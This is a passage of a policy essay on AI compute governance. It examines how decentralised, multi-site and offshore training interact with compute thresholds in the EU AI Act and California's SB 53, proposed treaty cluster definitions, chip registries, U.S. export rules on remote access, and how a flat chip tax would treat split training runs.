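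Companies still prefer single campuses, for reasons unrelated to compute thresholds. A long link adds a point of failure, every site needs its own permits, and a future training method might need more communication than the links can carry. Epoch AI notes that companies plan to build several multi-gigawatt data centres by 2030, although training across campuses is becoming easier. It expects developers to get as much power as they can at one site and to spread out only when they have to.

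### Open projects over the internet

Decentralised projects have much less compute. INTELLECT-1, a model whose training the start-up Prime Intellect organised in 2024, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. At its peak, the training run used 112 H100s in 14 groups, all belonging to contributors Prime Intellect had approved. The groups trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates.

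*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger model, with 72 billion parameters, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. At least 70 contributors took part over the whole run, with an average of about 17 and no more than 20 contributing to any one round. A validator tested samples of their updates to see whether they reduced the model's errors, then chose the best for each round and rewarded the contributors who made them through a blockchain. Heavy compression kept each exchange of updates to 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training.

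Covenant-72B is a capable model by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released that year and trained with almost twice as much compute. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, including one of everyday common sense (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, and Covenant-72B had better training data. The result does show that training over ordinary internet connections can produce a working model, which earlier attempts had left in doubt. Consilience, a decentralised model with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what it would get by guessing among four answers.

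Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports that the company Macrocosmos has since trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, on 48 separate chips in five American data centres. Each chip held only a sixteenth of the model, so a contributor needs one older chip instead of eight new ones. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. But the company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost, so the run used far less compute than Covenant-72B, which was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. At the reported 9,000 tokens per second, training on that many would have taken almost four years.

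The table compares each project's compute with Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. All the totals except INTELLECT-1's come from the 6 × N × D formula. The last row is included for contrast, because that project trains on donated chips instead of pooling machines over the internet. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the project, which does open research and publishes its code and training logs as it goes.

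| Project | Where it trained | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4 | Share of the EU's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 | 1/170 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet, approved contributors | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/1,700 | 1/35 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 | 1/21 |
| Orion-100B | Internet, the company's rented chips | 6.6 × 10^20 | 1/760,000 | 1/15,000 |
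| Marin 535B (planned total) | Donated chips | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1/200 | 1/4 |

Epoch AI predicts that decentralised training won't catch up with the frontier this decade. It found that the compute of the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the two would meet after about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that the projects can find enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, which simulates proteins, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Financial rewards seem to attract far more hardware than goodwill, which is presumably why Covenant-72B offered them.

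Growth has recently been slower than Epoch AI's trend. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and the two reports came out 15 months apart, so compute grew about fivefold a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but at that rate decentralised training would stay about as far behind the frontier as it is now.

The thresholds don't rise with the frontier, though, so decentralised projects could reach them much sooner. Counting from Covenant-72B's report in March 2026, the largest decentralised run would pass the EU's threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the start of 2028 if training compute grew twentyfold a year. At fivefold a year, it would pass them in early 2028 and mid-2029. Models trained with that much compute may be well behind the best ones by then, but their developers would still have legal duties.

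### Which rules dispersal weakens

Spreading a run over several sites, like renting from several cloud providers, doesn't reduce a model's total compute under the EU's Act, California's SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. But when the sites have many owners, it may be less clear who has to add up that total. In the EU, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the coordinator. For Covenant-72B, the Commission could start with the company behind it, Covenant AI. SB 53 is harder to apply because it refers to the computing power that "the person has used". A coordinator might argue that the contributors used the compute, and each contributor could point out that its own share was tiny. I doubt a court would accept this argument from a company that designed the model and directed the training, but if nobody directs a project, the court might find no one better to hold responsible than the individual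 contributors.

Checking the total is a bigger problem than defining it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the compute rules in the EU and the United States relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. A very large data centre uses so much power that a developer can hardly deny having it. Officials would have fewer such clues about dispersed machines, so they would depend more on the developer's honesty.

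A rule that applies only to a single cluster is weaker still, because spreading the chips out can change whether the rule applies, as well as what evidence regulators can find. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips, roughly the scale at which Executive Order 14110 required a cluster to be reported, but the chips were in several buildings. Whether they formed a "single data centre" would have depended on how officials defined the term, even though Meta was training one model and had no need to hide it.

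### A cluster definition in a proposed treaty

A rule can avoid this problem by defining a cluster by what its chips do together. In 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, drafted an international agreement that would require owners to register their clusters for monitoring. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) quotes the definition. It covers any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, if the chips meet any one of three conditions:

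- They are "physically co-located".
- The connections between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They "are networked to perform workloads together".

The computing limit is about 6,000 times lower than the one in Executive Order 14110. The drafters wanted it high enough that ordinary people would never exceed it by accident. They chose a connection speed of 25 gigabits per second because it is slower than the connections in AI data centres but faster than almost any home connection, and because they believed slower connections were impractical for training.

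Low-communication training undermines that belief. Covenant-72B's developers assumed that each contributor could download at no more than 500 megabits per second, a fiftieth of the treaty's limit, so the bandwidth condition wouldn't cover a run like theirs. The treaty's text still covers such distributed training under its last condition, because the machines were clearly performing a workload together.

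An inspector can count the chips in a room but may not be able to tell whether they are working with chips somewhere else. MIRI now proposes an additional limit that can be checked on site, which would require owners to register any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount on 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Memory matters because each site in data-parallel training has to hold a whole copy of the model. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites.

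Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models dispersed training and finds it feasible above existing thresholds, at roughly three times the hardware cost of training in one place. How much that cost would deter developers depends on what they want to avoid. Tripling a hardware budget to avoid publishing a safety report would make little sense, but a government or company facing an outright ban on training, as under MIRI's treaty, might consider it worthwhile.

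### Registers of chips and clusters

Most of the remedies that Rahman and MIRI recommend don't require officials to recognise a training run from the outside. The most important is a chip registry, a record of who owns each AI chip and where it is. If officials know that one company owns 50,000 chips, it matters less whether those chips are in one building or a hundred. Under MIRI's proposal, the participating countries would locate and begin tracking nearly all existing chips when the agreement took effect.

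The registry would have to be very complete, however, because a small share of the world's chips would be enough for a large training run. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, about 8,000 H100s, or one in 2,000 of that total, could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. Even if dispersal tripled the number needed, it would be about one in 650. Chips already sold are harder to trace than new ones, which only a few companies make and could report at each sale. This problem should shrink as the total stock grows and older chips wear out, provided that the owners of new chips also report every resale.

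Registering clusters would also tell officials which large groups of chips to monitor. A registry of owners can't show what the chips are doing, and a cluster register is only useful if owners comply or someone finds out that they haven't. MIRI therefore also wants inspections of suspicious sites, and rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblower programmes seem especially suited to dispersed training, because every extra site needs people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman also suggests using forensic accounting to look for payments for the hardware.

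Chips that count their own operations would be a more direct solution. They would give a total for each chip, wherever it was, but officials would still need to know which chips had worked on the same model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. On that timetable, decentralised projects may pass both the EU's and California's thresholds before the counters are in general use.

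### The dispute over compute thresholds

The best-known argument that dispersed training will defeat compute thresholds is *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay the policy writer Dean Ball wrote for Hyperdimensional soon after the veto of SB 1047 in 2024. Ball asks how many ways there are to divide up 10^26 operations. His main example is a rule that makes data centres identify customers whose computing exceeds a threshold. He argues that anyone who wants to avoid such a rule can learn from it exactly how to do so. He also expects decentralised training methods to improve quickly, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit.

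That last prediction has held up well. When Ball wrote, he didn't know whether a run could combine different kinds of chips or data centres with different owners, and developers have since done both. But his example is about identifying customers, and he is less convincing about thresholds on models, because splitting up a run doesn't avoid them. He shows that a model threshold needs evidence other than one data centre's records. He wasn't very worried about OpenAI or the other leading companies hiding their compute, and thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely.

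Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that decentralised training would still leave evidence. It cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who say that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even counting all of a company's sites together. A government could track these companies' chip purchases and ask cloud providers to share information about their customers. Many medium-sized data centres would also be hard to build in secret, because they would need conspicuous fibre connections.

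This is a strong reply for frontier models, and the evidence from Meta supports it, because training in more buildings hasn't created any new companies to watch. The reply is much weaker for a fixed threshold that frontier models have already passed. At 40% utilisation, about 2,900 H100s can reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and far more than a dozen companies can afford that many. The argument about fibre is also weaker now, because Covenant-72B's contributors used ordinary internet connections. A short list of owners would let regulators supervise the most capable models but wouldn't help them find every model the law covers.

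Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning could make decentralised training easier. Most of the machines in this kind of training only produce practice attempts, and they can use a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for every update. Prime Intellect used more than 800 groups of machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing Chinese model. Kryś and colleagues cite a study in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they say it is unclear whether decentralisation was the cause. Prime Intellect trained the next version, INTELLECT-3, in a conventional data centre. Even so, reinforcement learning takes a growing share of training compute, and it is the stage that least needs fast connections.

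Kryś and colleagues agree with Transformer that the largest companies will probably stay ahead. Low-communication methods change how developers can connect their chips, but they don't reduce the number of chips needed, and a large company can adopt any improvement that start-ups discover. For the same reason, they expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They are more concerned about how to oversee projects that have no central organiser, and whether anyone could shut one down. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines coordinate among themselves and continue when one drops out. A law such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act relies on a company that can turn its system off, and a network like this has no company in that position.

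No training project had reached that point when they wrote, and Covenant-72B didn't reach it either. Anyone could join, but a validator decided which updates to use in each round, and contributors exchanged updates through storage rented from one company, Cloudflare. An order to Covenant AI or Cloudflare would probably have interrupted the run, at least until the contributors found a replacement. Stopping the finished model is harder because its weights are public. But running such a model for many users still takes many specialised chips, usually in a data centre, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a government can intervene there.

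## Placing the training in another country

A government can order a data centre to stop work or open its records only if it has some power over the company that runs the centre. A developer might therefore try to avoid a compute threshold by training abroad. It could build its own data centre in another country, rent another company's chips there and control them over the internet, or divide one model's training between sites at home and abroad.

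Suppose a developer based in California wants to train a model with 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, the same total as in the cloud example. Whether training abroad helps it avoid the law depends on whether the law applies based on where the chips are, where the company is, or where it sells the model.

### The EU's market test

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether they are established or located within the Union" and regardless of where they trained the model. The European Commission's guidelines list many ways to place a model on the market, including a programming interface, a download from a public repository, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app and a copy installed on a customer's own machines. Once the Californian developer offers its model to EU customers in any of these ways, the Act counts all 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the developer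 did every operation in Malaysia. The developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before it offers the model there.

The same test applies to models trained in the EU. A company could train a model in Finland, sell it only in the United States, and generally have none of the Act's duties for that model, because using a data centre in the EU doesn't bring a model under these rules.

A developer could try to stay out of the EU market while other companies sell its model there. For example, it might license the model to a Canadian app maker that builds it into a product and sells that in the EU. The European Commission treats the model as on the EU market from that moment and the developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", the app maker becomes the provider instead.

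The exclusion therefore moves the duties to the app maker, which would have to assess the risks of a model it didn't train, possibly without knowing how much compute went into it. Most app makers would probably choose a different model. If the developer kept collecting fees on EU sales that its own licence forbade, the Commission could also argue that the exclusion wasn't unequivocal. So this option mainly suits developers that are willing to give up EU revenue.

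A developer could also keep the model on its own machines abroad and sell only the model's output. The guidelines partly cover this case, because they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". The second condition would cover a bank that used a model on servers in Brazil to decide on loans for people in Spain.

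The first condition is harder to interpret, because it doesn't specify where the third parties are. Read literally, it would cover an American company that uses a model internally to serve only Americans. The Commission can hardly have meant that, since the list is about the EU market, but the guidelines set no geographic limit. Purely internal research seems to fall outside the rules, because the Act's definition excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it places them on the market. A developer could therefore train a very large model outside the EU and experiment with it for months without any duties under the Act, unless it already planned to sell the model in the EU.

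### California's reach and rules limited to national soil

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. The definition has no condition on where the training happens. A Californian company that trains a frontier model in a data centre it builds or rents abroad is still a frontier developer, and must still add up all the compute it used for the model.

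The law's reach over companies based elsewhere is less certain. A California court would first need jurisdiction over the company, which is much easier to establish if the company sells to Californians. The company could then argue that a state can't regulate training outside its borders. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although most of the affected farms are in other states. But the pork law applies only to meat sold in California, whereas SB 53's definition of a developer doesn't depend on sales there. A foreign developer with no Californian customers would therefore have a better case than the pork producers did, and even if it lost, the state would struggle to collect a penalty. A developer with many users in California would probably have to comply wherever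 it trains.

A rule that covered only training on national soil would be much easier to avoid. Suppose a country required reports on any training above 10^26 FLOP within its borders. A developer could avoid reporting by doing the whole run in data centers it built or rented abroad. It could also split the run, doing 6 × 10^25 FLOP at home and 5.5 × 10^25 abroad, and stay below the threshold in both places even if the other country had the same rule. The table shows how much of the example's compute each kind of rule would count.

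| Rule | Own data centre abroad | Rented chips abroad | Divided between home and abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the developer sells the model in the EU | 1.15 × 10^26 | 1.15 × 10^26 | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| SB 53, for a company based in California | 1.15 × 10^26 | 1.15 × 10^26 | 1.15 × 10^26 |
| A rule on training within the home country | 0 | 0 | 6 × 10^25 |

Under the two laws in force, moving training to another country doesn't change the total compute that counts, but it makes that total harder for an outsider to check. A foreign cloud company has no duty to give its records to California, and inspectors from Brussels can't enter a data centre in Malaysia. Renting from several providers has a similar effect.

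### Chinese companies and chips in Southeast Asia

The best evidence that AI companies will use chips in another country to get around a rule comes from China, though it concerns export controls rather than training thresholds. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years the controls covered shipping the chips but not using them remotely. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, told the U.S. Commerce Department that Chinese companies could legally rent chips they weren't allowed to buy.

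The Associated Press reports that Megaspeed International, a company based in Singapore, provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips into China, but that would be smuggling, which is separate from renting out chips abroad.

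The U.S. government seems to believe that such arrangements are common. Its export rule of November 2026 contains a clause for data centres that were already supplying "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) probably would not have written this clause unless it knew of such data centres. In the Select Committee on the CCP's statement welcoming the rule, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, said China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years".

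None of this shows how much training Chinese companies did abroad. The rule's limit for "significant" computing power equals about 750 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26. At a data centre slightly above the limit, a customer would therefore have needed nearly all the chips for about a year to train a model covered by the EU's rules. Much larger data centres may have served Chinese customers, but without figures for what each customer rented, nobody can tell whether any model trained there was above a threshold.

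The companies may not have used the chips for training at all. Heim and Egan point out that a Chinese developer could send many smaller computing tasks abroad to free its chips at home for training. The foreign chips would then help it train a larger model without performing any of the operations that count toward the model's total training compute.

Companies also have a much stronger reason to avoid an export control than a threshold. A Chinese developer couldn't legally buy the best American chips, so renting them abroad gave it access it couldn't otherwise get. A developer above a compute threshold can keep its chips but has to test its model, report on it and protect it. The Chinese cases show that a company can run large computing jobs in another country without moving its staff, and that commercial providers will sell it the capacity. They also show how long a gap can last when a law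 covers a physical object but the value lies in using it. They don't show that any developer has gone abroad to stay below a training threshold.

### The American rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap by basing licence requirements on who uses the chips. Whether a shipment to an overseas data centre needs a licence depends on where the data centre's customers, or their ultimate parent companies, are headquartered. A subsidiary in Singapore with a Chinese parent therefore counts as Chinese. Chip exporters and data centres have to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

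Morrison Foerster adds that the rule still applies after the first sale. A data centre that bought its chips to serve European customers and later switched to Chinese ones would need a licence for the change. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops. This exemption could be hard to police because a company can train a language model on the same chips.

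The rule adds up computing power only across linked data centres. Twelve unlinked centres could each supply a Chinese company with the equivalent of 700 H100s and stay below the limit, but together they could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the company used them to train one model, BIS could argue that this made them linked, because the definition covers sites that share work as a unified whole. It is unclear whether connections set up by a customer would count. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether the rule adds them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. The firm also expects the limit and the method of addition to be key issues in the public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027.

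A separate part of the rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up with forbidden buyers. No licence is needed if the exporter reports the shipment and the recipient is a U.S. company or has a U.S. parent. The Californian developer could still build a data centre in Malaysia, but the U.S. government would know about it. A Malaysian company that wanted to build one for foreign developers would need the U.S. government's permission.

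The new rule is less strict about what travels between data centres. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. The earlier rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and new controls on exporting the weights of certain AI models. The new rule also removes the export category for model weights, which could have mattered for training divided between countries because the sites have to exchange weights or updates to them throughout the run.

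In 2025 Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to extend export controls to remote access. According to Tang, it has passed the House, but in mid-November 2026 senators were still working on their own proposals, including one that would let Congress review licences for sales of advanced chips to China. Lawler's bill would probably matter even with the new rule in place, because the rule controls chips on their way to overseas data centres and so seems to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips located in the United States.

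A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2026, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Support for tighter controls has grown since then. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* describes many Republicans joining Democrats in calling for them. But any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress convenes in January will have to be reintroduced.

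### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

The most drastic American proposal on where companies may build data centres is so far only a remark. At a White House news conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries", then said that they could, but that "we're going to put a tremendous tax on them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he presented this as a way to stay ahead of China and keep jobs in the United States. Trump also said his administration would block a proposed data centre in Finland.

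Trump admitted that he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan. He gave no rate or starting date and didn't specify which companies would pay. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that he named no legal authority for the tax, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centres overseas. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress. No order, regulation or bill to carry out the threat appears to have followed by early December.

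The remark also conflicts with the administration's export rule, which had taken effect the day before. The rule exempts U.S. companies from the new licences in five countries, making it easier for them than for their foreign competitors to build there. Domestic politics may explain some of the confusion. Rainey (2026) points out in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* that voters had just shown considerable hostility to new data centres in the midterm elections, which went badly for Trump's party. A policy that forces companies to build at home would put more data centres near those voters.

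If the tax became law as Trump described it, it would discourage developers from building data centres abroad. But a U.S. developer could still rent from a foreign company that owned the building and the chips, unless the tax also covered rented capacity. The tax would also fall on data centres that do no training, such as one in Finland used to answer questions from European users. Because the tax would be based on location, a developer could still divide its training however it liked within the United States.

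### How likely developers are to relocate

Developers might move training abroad because most countries have no compute threshold, and a developer can run a training job from anywhere with a good connection. Heim and Egan warned that if the United States regulated cloud computing alone, customers might turn to providers in less regulated countries, and cloud companies might move their business to foreign entities. They thought American dominance of the cloud market would make a purely domestic scheme effective in the short term but not the long term.

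A run at California's threshold is also small enough to move to another country. The earlier example used 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these need about 45 megawatts, which many countries could supply. Buying the chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost almost $1 billion, but renting them for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold would need a tenth of the chips, power and money. The common argument that only a few countries have the power and capital for AI training therefore applies to the largest models, not to every model the law covers.

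But the argument is a good one for the largest models. A developer that wants a site like the one in New Carlisle, with the computing power of 700,000 H100s, has to find investors willing to pay for it and a country with enough spare electricity. It can't move the site later if the host country adopts its own threshold.

Chip supply limits relocation at every scale. The advanced chips that developers want are mostly subject to American export controls wherever they are, so a country can't become a haven for AI training without American consent or its own supply of chips. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. It made this threat to keep chips from Chinese companies, but a future government could use the same method to enforce a training threshold.

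Security is another reason to stay. A developer that trains abroad has to keep its most valuable asset, the model's weights, in a building where another government's police and courts have authority. If it rents computing power, it also runs the risk that the provider will cut it off. Heim and Egan consider this an advantage of cloud computing for regulators, because a provider can restrict or end a customer's access at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after selling it.

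The most important reason for doubt is that relocation achieves little under present laws. The EU's duties depend on where a developer sells its model, so the developer has to leave the EU market to escape them. Suppose it has sales of $10 billion a year, a fifth of them in the EU. Leaving would cost it $2 billion a year in sales, more than ten times the price of the training run in the example. Complying with the Act would have to be extraordinarily expensive to make leaving worthwhile. A Californian company would have to move itself, not just its chips, to have any chance of escaping SB 53, and it would still want to sell to Californians.

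I therefore think developers are unlikely to move training abroad to avoid the current thresholds, although they will keep building abroad to find power and serve local customers. But a ban on training above a certain size, or a licence that governments often refused, would put them in much the same position as the Chinese companies, which had to choose between going abroad and going without, and went abroad.

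### What an international agreement would have to count

If countries agreed to apply the same threshold but each counted only the operations performed within its borders, a developer could still stay below it by splitting a run between them. The agreement would have to require counting all the operations that went into a model, in every country and at every stage, and make one company responsible for reporting the total.

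The countries would also need a common definition of training compute. The EU doesn't count compute used to generate synthetic data that the developer has published, and it accepts estimates that are up to 30% off, while SB 53 mentions neither. If each country used its own method for its part of the run, the developer could do each kind of work where it counted least, for example by generating synthetic data in a country that didn't count that compute.

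To check what developers reported, governments would have to combine records from data centres in different countries. The American export rule is a useful precedent because it identifies customers by their ultimate parent company rather than the address on the contract. An agreement would have to go further and add up each parent's use across all data centres, whether or not they are linked. Heim and Egan also suggest a simpler check, in which cloud companies would tell the U.S. government every six months how much computing power they had sold to each region. They proposed it partly to detect structuring, since a sudden rise in small contracts from one country could mean that developers there were splitting up their work. Several governments could pool these figures without naming any customers.

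Countries outside the agreement would be the hardest problem. About 8,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in a year, so one medium-sized data centre in a country that hadn't signed could host a run above the threshold. Members would have to track the chips they exported to such countries, or refuse to export them.

Governments would also have to decide which country counts the operations a chip performs. A Singaporean company might buy a chip made in Taiwan, install it in Malaysia and rent it to a developer in China. All four governments could claim responsibility for the chip, or each could leave it to the others. A chip tax avoids counting operations, but governments would still have to agree on which of them could tax the chip.

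## How a tax on every chip treats each kind of splitting

A chip tax depends only on the number of chips, so splitting training across stages, accounts or sites shouldn't matter as it does for compute thresholds. A short calculation can test this. The taxes that governments have adopted or considered so far are more complicated, and most have other purposes.

### Chip taxes in force and under discussion

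Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, lists two taxes on chips: a computer equipment tax, and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Data-centre operators, importers and exporters would pay them. Ramzanali wants taxes on AI to raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit the power of large companies. Kritik Bakis' *The Case for Taxing AI* (2025) calls energy, chips and compute time the most practical things to tax.

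Some supporters want a tax to slow AI down, mainly to protect jobs. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes such taxes, quotes the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson calling a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Slowing automation is a different aim from slowing the training of the most powerful models, since companies can automate a great deal of work with existing models. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, find a wider range of motives among lawmakers, including worries about global security. They complain that people began debating which tax to choose before anyone had settled what it was for.

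The best-known proposals in Congress don't tax each chip. Representative Greg Casar wants to tax the tokens that models process and use the revenue for housing, infrastructure and care for children and the elderly (*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, Osmonbekov, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use (*Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, Roll Call, 2026). The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a Senate bill, would tax "systemically important AI activity".

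The United States already charges a duty on AI chips, but with so many exemptions that few American developers pay it. President Trump's proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, public bodies and most other domestic uses. According to Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, the tariff applies only to chips within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion worth of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 "without meaningfully paying it".

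The remaining tariff falls mostly on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries. Reason's *Trump's 25 Percent Tariff on Chip Imports Is Really an Export Tax* (2026) explains why the administration might want this. In 2025 Trump let Nvidia and AMD sell some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, but the U.S. Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Taxing the chips when they enter the United States appears to avoid this ban. Importers can normally reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

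A broader tariff may follow, as the proclamation describes a second phase with duties on more kinds of chips and relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The Commerce Department's update on data-centre chips, which will help Trump decide whether to change the tariff, was due by 1 July, but Stan found it still unpublished in late August. Free Press Journal's *Trump Plans Chip Tariffs That Could Hit Servers & Laptops* reports that officials were considering duties on finished servers, with a duty-free allowance for each company based on the chipmaking capacity it commits to build in the United States. In early September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay nothing, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). No decision appears to have followed by early December.

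None of these is a flat tax on every AI chip, which is the kind that splitting is supposed not to affect.

### What one model would pay

The tax on a model depends on four quantities:

- t is the tax on one chip.
- L is the number of useful operations that a chip performs during its life.
- C is the number of operations that the model needs if the developer trains it in the most efficient way.
- η (the Greek letter eta) is the efficiency of the developer's actual arrangement compared with the most efficient one. If the same result takes three times as much chip time, η is 1/3.

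The developer uses enough chip time for C/η operations, which amounts to C/(ηL) chip lifetimes. Multiplying by the tax per chip gives the tax on the model:

T = tC/(ηL)

The numbers that follow are only illustrative. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations per second. If it works for four years (about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds), runs 80% of the time and reaches 40% of its peak speed while running, then:

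L = (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × 0.8 × (1.26 × 10^8) ≈ 4 × 10^22 FLOP

Training a model with 10^26 FLOP therefore uses up 2,500 chip lifetimes. At $5,000 per chip, the tax on that use is $12.5 million. Each chip runs for about 28,000 hours in four years, so the tax adds roughly $0.18 per hour of use, or 9%, to the $2 rental price assumed in earlier examples.

The formula has no term for the number of stages, accounts or buildings. If the developer divides the run into four stages of 4, 3, 2 and 1 × 10^25 FLOP, the tax on them is $5 million, $3.75 million, $2.5 million and $1.25 million, which again adds up to $12.5 million. Renting from three cloud companies gives the same total, because each company has paid the tax on its own chips and recovers it through its prices. The total stays the same even if the companies don't realise they share a customer, or if one of the contracts is in a shell company's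 name.

Spreading the chips over many sites can raise the tax but not lower it. If dispersal makes training a third as efficient, the developer needs three times as much chip time, and the tax on training the model rises by $25 million to $37.5 million. The developer also has to pay for the extra hardware.

The developer can lower the tax by getting more work out of each chip. A chip that lasts six years instead of four carries a third less tax per operation. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve the tax on a given number of operations, although it wouldn't change the count under the American thresholds. These savings come from using less hardware, so they don't get around the tax the way splitting gets around a threshold.

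T is also an average, because it spreads the tax a company paid when it bought a chip over everything the chip later does. Once the company owns the chip, it pays no more tax for another training run. The tax therefore affects how many chips companies buy much more than which jobs they run on them. A company with spare chips could train a very large model without paying more tax, although it would give up whatever it could have earned by using the chips for something else.

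### Why a threshold rewards splitting and a flat tax doesn't

In economics, a "notch" is a point where the total charge jumps. Until December 2014, a home buyer in Britain paid 1% of the whole price in tax on a home costing £250,000, but 3% on one costing a pound more, which raised the bill from £2,500 to £7,500. Many sales took place at or just below £250,000 and few just above it, a pattern known as bunching.

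A compute threshold is also a notch, although crossing it brings duties instead of a payment. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, sets its threshold at $100 million. Leaving aside the bill's revenue test, going from $99 million to $101 million takes a developer from having no duties to having all of them. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, puts the maximum fine at $20 million a day.

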